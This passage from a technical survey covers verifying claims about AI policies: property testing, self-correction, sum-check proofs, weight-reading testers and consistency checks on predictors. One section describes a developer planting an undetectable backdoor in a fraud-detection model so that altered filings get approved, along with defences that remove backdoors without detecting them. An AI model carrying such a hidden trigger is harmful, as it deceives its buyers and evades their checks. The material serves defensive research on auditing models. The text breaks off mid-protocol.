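Generated data is particularly risky for group comparisons. If a group makes up a share β of the generated situations, and τ is smaller than β, a conditional rate for the group can change by up to

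2τ / (β − τ)

between generated and real situations. With β = 10% and τ = 1%, the bound is 22 points. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared the survey answers of people simulated by language models with those of real people. Demographic identity predicted attitudes much more strongly among the simulated people, and some differences between groups didn't exist among real people at all. A difference between groups in an audit with such data might therefore come from the generator.

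Auditors can measure group differences from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 1,650 small classifiers, using neural networks to estimate the difference between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries and larger auditing networks improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal workings did. Internal access was decisive in a separate test, where the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's response to a different input. An auditor who can run the model can also guard against false reports by spot-checking them.

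The auditor can also check calibration by comparing rates. Suppose the agent predicts whether each deal will close. It is calibrated at 70% if 70% of the deals to which it assigns that probability close. The auditor therefore checks whether the rate at which deals are assigned 70% and close equals 0.7 times the rate at which deals are assigned 70%. If the agent assigns 70% to only 5% of deals, a calibration error of two percentage points changes the first rate by just 0.1 percentage points.

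Calibration becomes harder to check as models make fewer errors. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that the best possible estimate of calibration error, given m samples from a model that errs at rate ε, has an uncertainty proportional to the cube root of ε/m. To keep this uncertainty at a fixed fraction of ε, m must grow as 1/ε². Checking a model that errs a tenth as often therefore takes 100 times as many samples.

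### When the parties score situations differently

So far, any difference between the owner's answer and the firm's has been proof of a lie. This is reasonable if a program does the scoring, but people can honestly disagree about, for example, whether an offer was misleading. Couteau and colleagues allow the two parties' scores to differ by any amount on a share ρ of situations and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement, or mean mismatch, is then at most

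κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

The protocol uses the splitting method, but the firm rejects only if its score differs from the owner's in more than a fraction g/2 of the descents. If the scores are not just 0 or 1, the firm draws a random threshold and counts a mismatch when it falls between the two scores.

Suppose the firm and the owner use yes-or-no scores and disagree on 0.5% of situations, so κ = 0.005. With g = 0.02, the cutoff is 1%. Apart from sampling error, the mismatch rate is at most 0.5% if the owner is honest and at least 1.5% if its claim is false. The firm has to distinguish these two rates, which is much harder than finding a single false answer. For a total error of 1%, the protocol requires about 34,000 evaluations by the firm and 2.3 million by the owner. The firm would still need more evaluations if it worked alone, about 106,000.

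The protocol works only if g is more than twice κ. For yes-or-no scores, Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can work if g is less than 2κ. Suppose the parties may disagree on 1.5% of situations, and the firm's own scoring gives a rate of 57.5%. By the owner's scoring, the rate could be 59%, which the firm must accept, or 56%, which it must reject. The firm can't tell these cases apart, because its own scores are the same in both and a dishonest owner in the second can answer exactly as an honest owner would in the first. If the parties may disagree on 5% of situations, which seems plausible for a judgement such as whether an offer was misleading, g would have to exceed ten percentage points.

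The firm needs fewer evaluations if the two parties' scores are close everywhere but seldom identical, as with ratings on a fine scale. It can then count only differences larger than γ. In an example with γ = 0.1, ρ = 0 and g = 0.21, this reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of about 20, ignoring constants.

The proof concerns the rate under the owner's scoring rule. The parties assume a limit on disagreement, but the protocol doesn't check it. If the owner's judges are more lenient than the firm's in a larger share of situations than assumed, the firm may accept a claim it should reject.

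## Testing the structure of a function and correcting its rare errors

A rate such as the agent's 60% averages scores for single situations, but other claims relate a policy's actions in different situations. For example, the negotiating agent's owner might claim that the agent never refuses an offer better than one it would accept. No single action can refute this, so the firm has to compare the agent's answers to related offers. Property testing provides such comparisons, the best known of which is a test of linearity.

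### Testing linearity with three queries

Let f map each string of n bits to a single bit, and let addition work bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. Equivalently, there is a fixed set of positions such that f(x) is 1 exactly when x has an odd number of 1s in those positions. There are 2ⁿ linear functions, one for each set of positions.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced the linearity test in 1990. The tester picks x and y at random, queries the function f at x, y and x + y, and rejects if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y). A linear function always passes. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) shows that any function that passes with probability at least 1 − ε differs from some linear function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

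If f is more than 1% away from every linear function, each round detects this with probability above 1%, and the probability that all 299 rounds fail to detect it is below 5%. The 299 rounds take 897 queries for any n, even though at n = 100 there are already about 10³⁰ inputs and as many linear functions.

The proof is short. For each set S of positions, let c_S be the share of inputs on which f agrees with the linear function for S, minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, and the test passes with probability

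½ + ½·Σ c_S³

The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c_S times the sum of the squares. The squares sum to 1, so this bound equals the largest c_S. If the test passes with probability at least 1 − ε, some c_S is therefore at least 1 − 2ε, so f disagrees with the linear function for S on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

The test can reject functions that are nearly linear. Each round makes three queries, so if f differs from a linear function on 0.1% of inputs, a round fails with probability up to 0.3%. The probability that such a function passes all 299 rounds can be as low as 41%.

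*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes the role of this test in probabilistically checkable proofs, which are long proofs that a verifier checks by reading a few positions. The verifier first uses the test to reject any proof that is far from the table of a linear function, so its later checks can assume that the proof encodes one.

### Testing whether better offers do better

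The owner's claim about offers is that the agent's policy is monotone. Each offer x has n yes-or-no terms, such as whether payment is immediate, coded so that 1 is always better for the agent. The policy f(x) is 1 if the agent accepts the offer and 0 if it refuses. It is monotone if changing a term from 0 to 1 never turns an acceptance into a refusal.

The edge test picks a random offer and a random term and queries the policy on both versions of the offer. It rejects if the policy accepts the worse version and refuses the better one.

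The number of pairs the test needs can be bounded by considering how to repair the policy one term at a time. The repair swaps the two answers in every bad pair for the first term, then for the second, and so on. Repairing one term never increases the number of bad pairs for another, so the policy is monotone after n steps. Each bad pair leads to at most two changed answers, so if a share p of all pairs is bad, the repair changes at most a share pn of the answers. In a policy that is ε-far from monotone, at least a share ε/n of the pairs must therefore be bad, and the test needs on the order of n/ε queries.

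With 20 terms, there are 1,048,576 possible offers. If ε = 5%, at least 0.25% of pairs are bad, and 1,197 pairs are enough for 95% confidence.

The edge test needs more queries as n grows, unlike the linearity test. The best known tester needs only about √n queries, and *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no tester can do much better.

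As with broken promises, a policy that is close to monotone can still fail on the offers that matter most. Suppose the agent accepts every offer except the best one. It differs from a monotone policy on about one offer in a million, and 1,197 random pairs would have only a 0.2% chance of revealing the fault. A policy can also be monotone but unreasonable, such as one that refuses every offer. And the test gives every combination of terms the same weight, although many may never occur in practice.

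### Distance under an unknown distribution

The firm would prefer to measure the distance between two policies as the probability that they act differently in a random real situation. It can sample such situations but doesn't know their distribution D. A distribution-free tester must work for every D.

Without a prover, not knowing the distribution D can remove most of the advantage of testing over learning. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020), in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing*, study testers that see only random labeled examples. For unions of k intervals, on the order of √k examples are enough if the tester knows D, but at least on the order of k/log k are necessary if it doesn't, while learning takes on the order of k. Monotone functions and juntas (functions that depend on only a few features) are exceptions, since testing them takes far fewer examples than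 learning them.

Choosing which examples to label can reduce the number of labels a tester needs. In *Active Tolerant Testing*, Blum and Hu (2017) give a tester that draws many unlabeled examples from D and requests labels for a few of them. It estimates the error of the best union of d intervals to within ε, using a number of labels that does not depend on d, although the number of unlabeled examples does. It is also tolerant, meaning that it accepts functions that are merely close to the class. Because it requests labels only for real examples, this kind of tester would suit the firm if changing one term of an offer often produced an offer that nobody would make.

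A prover helps with a much wider range of properties. Aaronson and colleagues give distribution-free proofs of proximity for every property that a circuit of low depth can decide from the full table of a policy's answers. Monotonicity qualifies, because a circuit can check all the pairs in parallel. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The parties convert the claim into random checksums on the table. A table with the property satisfies them. If the table is ε-far from the property under D, then with high probability no table that satisfies the checksums is close to it under both D and the uniform distribution.
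2. The firm draws on the order of 1/ε situations from D, queries the policy on them, and adds the answers as further conditions.
3. The owner proves, with an existing protocol for the uniform distribution, that the table is close to one that satisfies all the conditions.

The second step handles a table that fails the claim only in real situations. Any two tables that satisfy the checksums differ in many places, so at most one of them is close to the true table under the uniform distribution. If such a table exists, it disagrees with the policy in more than a fraction ε of real situations. When ε is 5%, 59 samples include a disagreement with probability above 95%, in which case the new conditions exclude that table. All the other tables are far from the true one under the uniform distribution, so the existing protocol detects the lie.

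For N possible offers, the firm makes about τ + 1/ε queries and the parties exchange about N/τ + 1/ε bits. They can choose any τ up to √N. With a million possible offers and τ = √N, both numbers are around 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But if offers had 100 terms instead of 20, √N would be about 10¹⁵ and the table would have about 10³⁰ entries. The honest prover's running time grows at least linearly with the size of that table.

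Verification takes much less work when a property depends only on how many 1s the table contains. The firm then needs on the order of 1/ε samples, and the messages take about log²N/ε bits. Without a prover, testing some properties of this kind takes nearly N^(1/3) queries, or about 10,000 when N is a trillion. For other properties, not knowing D makes verification harder even with a prover. Assuming strong pseudorandom generators exist, some properties that take only 1/ε queries to test under the uniform distribution require at least on the order of √(εN) queries or bits of communication in any distribution-free proof. Aaronson and colleagues leave the search for more efficient monotonicity protocols to future work.

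### Self-correction

A proof of proximity allows a small share of wrong answers, which may include the one the firm needs. For linear functions, the firm can correct these errors. Suppose f differs from a linear function L on at most a fraction δ of inputs. To find L(x), the firm picks a random input r and computes f(x + r) − f(r).

Since r is uniformly random, f(r) is wrong with probability at most δ. Adding a fixed x to r gives another uniformly random input, so f(x + r) is also wrong with probability at most δ. The two errors may be correlated, but the probability of at least one is at most 2δ. If neither occurs, then

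f(x + r) − f(r) = L(x + r) − L(r) = L(x)

The result is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2δ for every x, including inputs on which f is always wrong. If δ is 1%, one attempt succeeds at least 98% of the time, and the majority answer from 15 attempts, each with a new random r, is wrong with probability below one in a billion. These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses x, as long as the adversary can't predict r.

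The linearity test certifies f only on average, but combined with self-correction it guarantees that the corrected answer equals L(x) in each situation. L(x) may still not be the desired answer. An agent that continues to act on f will also still make the original mistakes, so its owner would have to deploy the corrected version.

Self-correction also makes it easy to test linearity under an unknown distribution. After establishing that δ is at most 1%, the firm draws real situations and compares f(x) with one corrected value for each. If f differs from L in more than 5% of real situations, each comparison exposes this with probability at least 4.9%, so 60 comparisons are enough for 95% confidence. Aaronson and colleagues generalize this idea to subsets of a self-correctable class, converting any proof of proximity for the uniform distribution into a distribution-free one. The conversion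 adds on the order of t/ε queries, where t is the number of queries per correction.

The same method works for any function with a random self-reduction, a way to compute f(x) from the function's values at several inputs, each uniformly random on its own. A polynomial of degree d over a large enough finite field has a reduction with d + 1 queries, so one attempt is right with probability at least 1 − (d + 1)δ. For functions that depend on only k of their input bits, *Local Correction of Juntas* (2011) gives a method that uses on the order of 2ᵏ queries and allows an error rate below 2^(−k−3). For k = 10, that is about 2,000 queries and an error rate below 0.012%.

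Monotone functions have no such reduction. Suppose the agent accepts every offer with more than 10 favorable terms out of 20 and refuses every offer with fewer. There are 184,756 offers with exactly 10, and none of them is at least as good as another on every term. The agent can accept or refuse each of these independently and remain monotone, so its answer to any one of them cannot be inferred from its answers to all other offers.

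### Cleaning a model without finding the fault

A model's rare errors may be deliberate. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent filings. The model is 90% accurate, but its developer has hidden a backdoor in it. Only the developer knows how to make a small change to the address on a filing so that the model approves it. Work from 2022 showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

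Goldwasser and colleagues show that the buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. To get a clean prediction for a suspicious input, the buyer queries the model on random inputs, where it is usually right, and computes the prediction from the answers, as in self-correction. The clean predictions are nearly the same whatever the developer planted. An existing defense called randomized smoothing queries inputs close to the suspicious one, which isn't enough because the developer can corrupt that whole neighborhood without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy.

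The method requires the model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with random samples. It also requires the true labels to be close to a function with a suitable structure. This assumption concerns the true labels, so the developer can't violate it by tampering with the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three kinds of function, all for uniformly random inputs.

In the first, the inputs are strings of n bits, and each of the numbers c_S from the linearity test is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin queries the model to find the sets S with large c_S. It finds the same sets for every sufficiently accurate model, with or without a backdoor. The buyer then estimates each c_S from its own labeled samples and builds a new model from these estimates. This method covers decision trees of depth log₂ n, which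 researchers conjecture no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from random examples alone. But the original model must already be extremely accurate. With 128 features and trees of depth 7, the proof allows at most one error in about 590,000 inputs.

The second result concerns linear functions of n real-valued features on a bounded convex region. Since x + r may lie outside the region, the buyer instead picks two random points on a line with x, each uniformly distributed over the region. The buyer extrapolates linearly from the model's outputs at these points to estimate the value at x, then takes the median of several such estimates. This requires no labeled samples, while learning a linear function requires on the order of n. However, the two points tend to be far from x, so extrapolation magnifies small errors by a factor of up to 20n. For example, if a model predicts house prices from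 100 features, guaranteeing a corrected price within $10,000 requires both the model and some linear formula to be within $5 of the true price for most houses. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version uses labeled samples to reduce the growth in error from order n to order n^0.9.

For polynomials of degree d, the buyer uses d + 1 points on a line, and errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d. Goldwasser and colleagues show that rapid growth is unavoidable if the corrected value must be close to the true polynomial's value. An example is a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, where |x| is the distance of x from the center. The polynomials 0 and (1 − |x|²)² differ by less than 0.0001 on all but about one part in 10²² of the ball, but at the center they equal 0 and 1. Random queries to a slightly inaccurate model therefore can't determine the value at the center.

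### Finding more functions with this structure

The usefulness of these results depends on how many practical tasks have a random self-reduction. Until recently, experts had to find reductions by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, automate the search with a system that queries a program on related random inputs and looks for an equation that connects the answers. A version in which language models suggest the inputs found reductions for 64 of 80 mathematical functions. The system also found the first known reduction for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a common component of neural networks. If a = σ(x + r) and b = σ(r), then

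σ(x) = a(1 − b) / (a + b − 2ab)

A reduction for one component doesn't give a reduction for a network that combines thousands of them.

A neural network's rare errors can still be corrected if the task has the right structure. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses such a reduction in a proof about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The task is to combine a long sequence of operations from a group, such as rearrangements of a deck of cards. Inserting random rearrangements and their inverses between the steps turns any sequence into a uniformly random one, and undoing the first and last of them recovers the original answer. A model that is usually right on random sequences can therefore help solve any given sequence. This method relies on the algebra of the task and would work equally well with any other accurate model.

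General neural policies have no known structure of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for functions with no structure at all, cleaning a model with k samples and q queries is no better than learning the function with on the order of k + q samples, because the value at one input gives no information about the value at any other. The firm can test how often the negotiating agent breaks promises, or whether it is close to monotone, but has no general way to turn the result into a guarantee for a particular offer. The owner could make some guarantees possible by building the agent around a function with a known self-reduction, although this would restrict what the agent can do. All these methods use only the model's answers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether access to its code or weights would let the buyer correct more kinds of model.

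## Claims about a model whose weights are open

With the methods so far, the firm can learn about a policy only by running it. If the negotiating agent's owner also publishes the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns a situation into an action), the firm has a complete description of the policy. In principle, the firm could settle any claim about the policy by calculation, but this may take far too long.

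Access to the weights helps most with universal claims, such as "this agent never breaks a promise in any situation that n bits can describe". Queries can't establish such a claim. With n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ situations, so queries would almost certainly miss a single violation. Even if a query did hit the violation, an untrusted owner could hide it by giving a false answer.

### Why universal claims are hard to check

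One situation in which a policy behaves badly refutes the claim that it behaves well in every situation, and anyone can verify the refutation by running the policy once. If no such situation exists, there may be no comparably short proof of the claim. Claims with short refutations form the complexity class coNP, and claims with short proofs form NP.

Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, prove that universal claims are hard to check even for networks with yes-or-no inputs, three hidden nodes and one output. Each hidden node computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The network outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the results is positive, and 0 otherwise. A fast method for deciding whether a given network of this kind always outputs 0 would solve every problem in NP quickly.

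The proof hides a puzzle in the weights. Take the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 10, which add up to 26, and ask whether some of them add up to exactly half, or 13. Each number has an input that selects it, and a fifth input switches the network on. Let c be the sum of the selected numbers. When the switch is on, the network computes

1/26 − ReLU(c/26 − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − c/26)

If c = 13, the result is 1/26 and the network outputs 1. Any other c differs from 13 by at least 1, so the subtracted terms come to at least 1/26 and the network outputs 0. The network therefore outputs 1 only for the selections {3, 10} and {5, 8}. With 100 very long numbers instead of four, the weights still define the puzzle completely, but no known method solves every such puzzle quickly.

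Comparing two versions of a model raises the same difficulty, because two networks agree on every input exactly when a third network, which computes the difference between their outputs, always outputs 0.

NP-hardness means only that some networks are hard to check, and the owner's network may be easy to check. But under cryptographic assumptions, no one can efficiently find certain behaviors that appear only on a rare trigger, even with all the weights.

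### Counting violations with sum-check

A weak verifier can still check a universal claim with the help of a powerful prover. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990, lets a prover convince a verifier of the exact number of inputs that satisfy a formula. A universal claim is the special case in which the number of violations is zero.

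The parties first turn the formula into a polynomial. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The polynomial equals the formula on 0s and 1s, but it can also be evaluated at other numbers.

Suppose the agent breaks its promise when the sum at stake is large (x₁ = 1) and either the deadline is close (x₂ = 1) or the other side is inexperienced (x₃ = 1). The polynomial is

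g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃)

It equals 1 in three of the eight situations. An honest owner proves this as follows, with all arithmetic modulo the prime 101:

1. The owner leaves the first variable open, adds up g over all values of the other two, and sends the result, s₁(X) = 3X. The firm checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 3. It then picks a random number, say 5, and computes s₁(5) = 15.
2. The owner fixes x₁ = 5, leaves the second variable open, and sends s₂(X) = 5X + 5. The firm checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 15, picks 7, and computes s₂(7) = 40.
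3. The owner fixes x₂ = 7 as well and sends s₃(X) = 35 − 30X. The firm checks that s₃(0) + s₃(1) = 40, picks 2, and computes s₃(2) = −25.
4. The firm works out g(5, 7, 2) = 5 × (7 + 2 − 14) = −25 itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Now suppose the owner claims that there are no violations. It can't send 3X in the first round, because the two values must add up to 0, so it has to send a different line, such as s₁(X) = 0. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the firm's random number misses that point with probability at least 100/101. If the firm picks 5, the owner is committed to the value 0 when the true value is 15, and it has to lie again in the next round. In the last round the firm computes the true value itself, so the owner escapes detection only if one of the three random numbers lands where the two lines meet. The probability of this is at most 3/101.

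If a formula has n variables and its polynomial has degree at most d in each, a false count passes with probability at most nd/p, where p is the prime. The prime must be larger than the largest possible count, because otherwise a count of p would look like 0. With n = 100, d = 10 and a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, a false count passes with probability below 10⁻²⁷. The bound does not depend on the number of violations. The firm need not keep its random numbers secret, but the owner must send each polynomial before learning the next number.

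The firm needs the weights for the last step. The point (5, 7, 2) isn't a situation, so the firm can't learn the value of g there by querying the policy, and has to evaluate the formula, which it can derive from the weights. A network whose weights have limited precision is equivalent to a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and the parties can turn the circuit into one formula by adding a variable for the value of each gate. The number of rounds then grows with the size of the circuit.

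### What the honest prover has to compute

To produce s₁, the honest owner sums the polynomial over all settings of the remaining variables, which generally means going through all 2ⁿ situations. For n = 40 that is about a trillion, which a large company could manage. For n = 100, a machine that handled 10¹⁸ situations per second would need about 40,000 years, so even an honest owner couldn't prove a true claim.

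A better protocol can't remove this obstacle in general. If an honest owner needed only the weights and polynomial time, the firm could decide the claim alone by running both sides of the protocol. It would then have a fast method for an NP-hard problem. An owner can get around the obstacle only if it knows something useful that is hard to extract from the weights, for example because it designed the network around a short proof of the claim.

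Later protocols make the prover's work feasible when the computation itself is feasible. One of them, the GKR protocol, applies sum-check to a computation layer by layer. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the range of such protocols. For a problem that a computer can solve in time T with a polynomial amount of memory, the prover's time is polynomial in T and the verifier's is polynomial in the input length n. The result covers T up to n^O(log n). If the constant in the exponent is 1, that is about 2 × 10¹³ steps for n = 100, so trying all 10³⁰ situations is well outside this range.

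### Testing a network by reading a few weights

Property testing can avoid both the exhaustive search and the prover, but it gives a weaker conclusion. Czumaj and Sohler study testers that read individual weights instead of querying the network's outputs. Their basic network has n inputs, one hidden layer of m nodes, a single output, and weights between −1 and 1.

One definition of distance is based partly on changes to the weights. A network is (ε, δ)-close to computing a function f if changing at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer could produce a network that disagrees with f on at most a fraction δ of inputs. Otherwise it is (ε, δ)-far. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden nodes and ε = 1%, up to 10,000 weights can change in the first layer and up to 10 in the second.

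To test whether a network always outputs 0, the tester examines a random piece of it:

1. It picks s inputs and t hidden nodes at random, and reads the weights that connect them to each other and to the output.
2. It scales up the small network's final sum to the size of the full network's, and subtracts a safety margin of εnm/16.
3. It tries all 2ˢ settings of the chosen inputs. If any of them gives a positive result, it rejects.

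It reads on the order of ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶ weights, whatever the size of the network, where λ is the acceptable probability of error. Czumaj and Sohler prove this for every δ down to e^(−n/16).

The proof first shows that a far network has an input on which the final sum exceeds εnm/8. If there were no such input, one could take about εm hidden nodes that push the output up and change their weights so that they push it down as strongly as possible. On any input with more than n/4 ones, this would lower the sum by at least εnm/8, enough to make the output 0. Nearly all inputs have that many ones, so the network would be close, which is a contradiction. Because a far network has an input with such a large sum, a random piece of the network preserves enough of that sum to exceed the margin.

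A network that always outputs 0 passes because setting the unsampled inputs to 0 gives an ordinary input, on which the full network's sum isn't positive. Sampling the hidden nodes adds error, but with high probability the error stays within the margin for all 2ˢ settings of the sampled inputs at once.

The result is asymptotic, and its constants are too large for practical use. With ε = 10% and 95% confidence, the published formulas give s ≈ 556 million inputs and t ≈ 57 trillion hidden nodes, and the tester must then try 2ˢ settings. Czumaj and Sohler did not try to optimize the constants. They extend the test to networks with several outputs and any fixed number of hidden layers, for functions that are constant except when all inputs are 0. But the number of weights the test reads grows quickly with depth. For ℓ hidden layers and a single output, it is on the order of 1/ε^(8ℓ), up to logarithmic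 factors, which is 10⁸⁰ for ten layers and ε = 10%.

### When running the network on random inputs fails

Reading a model's weights can reveal faults that random inputs would practically never trigger. Czumaj and Sohler construct a network with two groups of inputs, the second twice as large as the first. Each 1 in the first group raises the output, and each 1 in the second lowers it by twice as much, so the network outputs 1 only if the first group contains more than twice as many ones as the second. A random input usually has about twice as many ones in the second group as in the first, so it practically never makes the network output 1.

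With a million inputs and groups of 30,000 and 60,000, the network outputs 1 on a random input with probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰. It is still ε-far from always outputting 0, for ε = 0.0009%, because on its bad inputs the final sum is too large for that many weight changes to cancel. As the network grows, the expected number of random inputs needed to find a fault grows exponentially, while the number of weights the tester reads stays fixed. But for this ε, the published sample size exceeds 10³⁰ hidden nodes, so the tester would read all of a million-input network.

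### What "far" means for a network

A network is far from always outputting 0 if no small set of changes to its weights would make it output 0 on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The unchanged network must therefore output 1 on more than a fraction δ of inputs, but δ can be as small as e^(−n/16), so a far network may misbehave only rarely.

A network that is "close" to one that never misbehaves can still misbehave on almost every input. Consider a network with 1,000 hidden nodes in which only one node has any nonzero weights. That node's incoming and outgoing weights are all 1, so the network outputs 1 on every input except the all-zero input. Setting the outgoing weight to 0 makes the output always 0. If an output of 1 stands for a broken promise, the original network breaks its promise in almost every situation, but it differs from a network that never does in only 0.1% of the second-layer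 weights, so a valid tester may accept it.

Czumaj and Sohler show that this is typical of large networks. If ε isn't too small, every network with one hidden layer is close either to always outputting 0 or to the OR function, which outputs 1 unless all inputs are 0. For networks with 100,000 inputs and at least 50 hidden nodes, ε = 2% is large enough when δ = 1%. Both functions are monotone, so under this definition a monotonicity tester can accept every network of that size without reading any weights. The edge test in the previous section, which measures distance by the share of wrong answers, gives the firm more information about how the agent treats better offers.

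An acceptance therefore offers the firm little comfort, because the owner doesn't have to make the small repair. A rejection is strong evidence against the universal claim, because the tester has probability at least 1 − λ of accepting a network that always outputs 0. But a rejection doesn't give the firm a bad input to show the owner. A tester that never rejects a correct network must read at least on the order of m weights, because if it reads fewer, some choice of the unread weights would make the network always output 0. Czumaj and Sohler's tester of this kind reads only slightly more than that, and it rejects only when it has found a bad input.

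### Real situations instead of uniform ones

The definition above gives all situations equal weight. In the distribution-free version, δ is measured under an unknown distribution D, and the tester can draw situations from D and read their bits one at a time. Czumaj and Sohler prove that in this setting, for every constant k > 1, testing whether a network with n inputs always outputs 0 takes at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries. With a million inputs and k = 10, that is about 250,000 queries, ignoring constants.

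For example, when k = 2, the inputs form secret pairs, and in every real situation exactly one pair is on. Half of the hidden nodes raise the output and half lower it, and every first-layer weight is 1 or −1. In a harmless network, independent coin tosses set the weights into the nodes that raise the output, while in a harmful one, the two inputs of a pair have the same weight at each of those nodes.

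The ReLU makes this small difference change the network's output. With independent weights, an upward node receives 2, 0 or −2 from the pair and passes on 0.5 on average. With equal weights, it receives 2 or −2 and passes on 1 on average. The downward nodes pass on about 0.56 in both networks, so in real situations the output is 0 with independent weights and 1 with equal weights. A tester that reads individual weights finds only random values until it happens to read weights from both members of a pair, which takes on the order of √n queries.

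This rules out a test that takes the same amount of work regardless of the network's size, but the firm can still test the network by running it on random situations. If a network is (ε, δ)-far under D, it misbehaves in more than a fraction δ of real situations, so for δ = 1% the same 299 random situations as in earlier tests are enough. Each run uses all nm first-layer weights, which is much more work than the lower bound, but companies routinely run networks this way.

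### Whether a predictor's probabilities fit together

Some universal claims are about how a model's answers relate to one another. For example, the owner of a model that predicts negotiations may claim that all its probabilities are consistent, meaning they could come from a single joint distribution.

Interest in this claim comes partly from proposals to base safety on honest prediction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that would estimate, among other things, the probability of future harms. Its answers should approximate the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities that follow from the evidence and prior assumptions) and should not be skewed to please users. *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) studies whether anyone can verify in polynomial time that such a predictor's answers to many conditional-probability questions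 are consistent.

Current models often fail simple versions of this test. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a model that assigns both main parties a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. A trader could sell the model a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out at most $1. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) reports similar errors in Jev, a commercial model that answers with probabilities. The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times the variation between repeated calls. For three mutually exclusive labels, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average.

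Less obvious inconsistencies involve conditional probabilities. Suppose a predictor assigns an 80% probability to a deal closing if the agent made a promise and 50% if it didn't. It also assigns an 80% probability to the agent having made a promise if the deal closed and 20% if it failed. Each number is plausible, but no joint distribution fits all four. The first three imply that for every four negotiations with both a promise and a deal, there is one with only a promise, one with only a deal, and one with neither. The last probability would then have to be 50%.

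Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, studies how hard it is to find such conflicts when x and y are long strings of bits and circuits compute p(x|y) and p(y|x). If no probability is zero, the two conditionals are consistent exactly when

p(x₁|y₁)·p(y₁|x₂)·p(x₂|y₂)·p(y₂|x₁) = p(y₁|x₁)·p(x₁|y₂)·p(y₂|x₂)·p(x₂|y₁)

for every choice of x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. In the example, the left side is 0.064 and the right side is 0.016. One failure is a short refutation, so consistency is another universal claim. Emerson proves that it is coNP-complete, or as hard as any claim in coNP, although the verifier has both circuits in full. Open weights alone therefore don't make it easy to check.

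The hardness proof uses a predictor that may be inconsistent at a single value of x among 2ⁿ, where it gives one outcome about twice the probability it should have. Random checks would almost never find this inconsistency. The proof does not rule out an efficient test of whether a predictor is consistent in most cases, which may be enough for some purposes.

Zero probabilities make exact checking even harder, because a conflict may appear only along a chain of answers. In one of Emerson's examples, x and y each have three values, and every group of four passes the test above because both sides are zero. But following the conditionals around a loop of six combinations halves the probability three times, so the first combination's probability would have to equal one eighth of itself. With long strings, such loops can be exponentially long, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which means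 it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

Interactive proofs cover all of these problems in principle. When no probability is zero, the parties can use sum-check to prove that the number of failing groups of four is zero. The honest prover's calculation is again infeasible in general. Emerson also concludes that we must expect models flexible enough to represent any efficient computation to give inconsistent conditionals sometimes, so an owner's claim of perfect consistency may be false.

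Checking small groups of questions separately takes less work, but it proves less. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests pairs of statements and notes that passing every such test doesn't establish one joint distribution for all of a model's beliefs. Suppose a predictor considers three yes-or-no questions and, for each pair, assigns probability 1 to the two answers being opposite. Each pair is consistent on its own, but the three answers can't all differ from one another because there are only two possible answers.

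Even a complete proof of consistency would not show that the probabilities are right, because a predictor could take all its answers from one invented joint distribution and pass every check. The firm would still have to compare the predictions with what happens in real negotiations, as in the calibration audits described earlier.

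## Two competing provers, and proofs that rest on human judgement

When a verifier can question two rival provers, each prover can point out the other's lies, so the verifier doesn't have to find them all itself. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses this idea to choose between two models. In its example, a biologist has two models that predict how proteins interact, and each true answer requires an expensive laboratory experiment.

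Let h₀ and h₁ be the two models. The verifier must choose a model h that satisfies, with high probability,

L_D(h) ≤ α · min(L_D(h₀), L_D(h₁)) + η

where η is an additive margin. The guarantee must hold if at least one prover follows the protocol, whatever the other does. The verifier doesn't know which prover is honest.

### Checking one disagreement

Suppose the models predict whether two proteins bind, and the biologist will accept a model that errs up to two percentage points more often than the better one. The simplest protocol has four steps:

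1. The biologist draws random pairs of proteins and sends them to both provers.
2. Each prover reports the true result for every pair.
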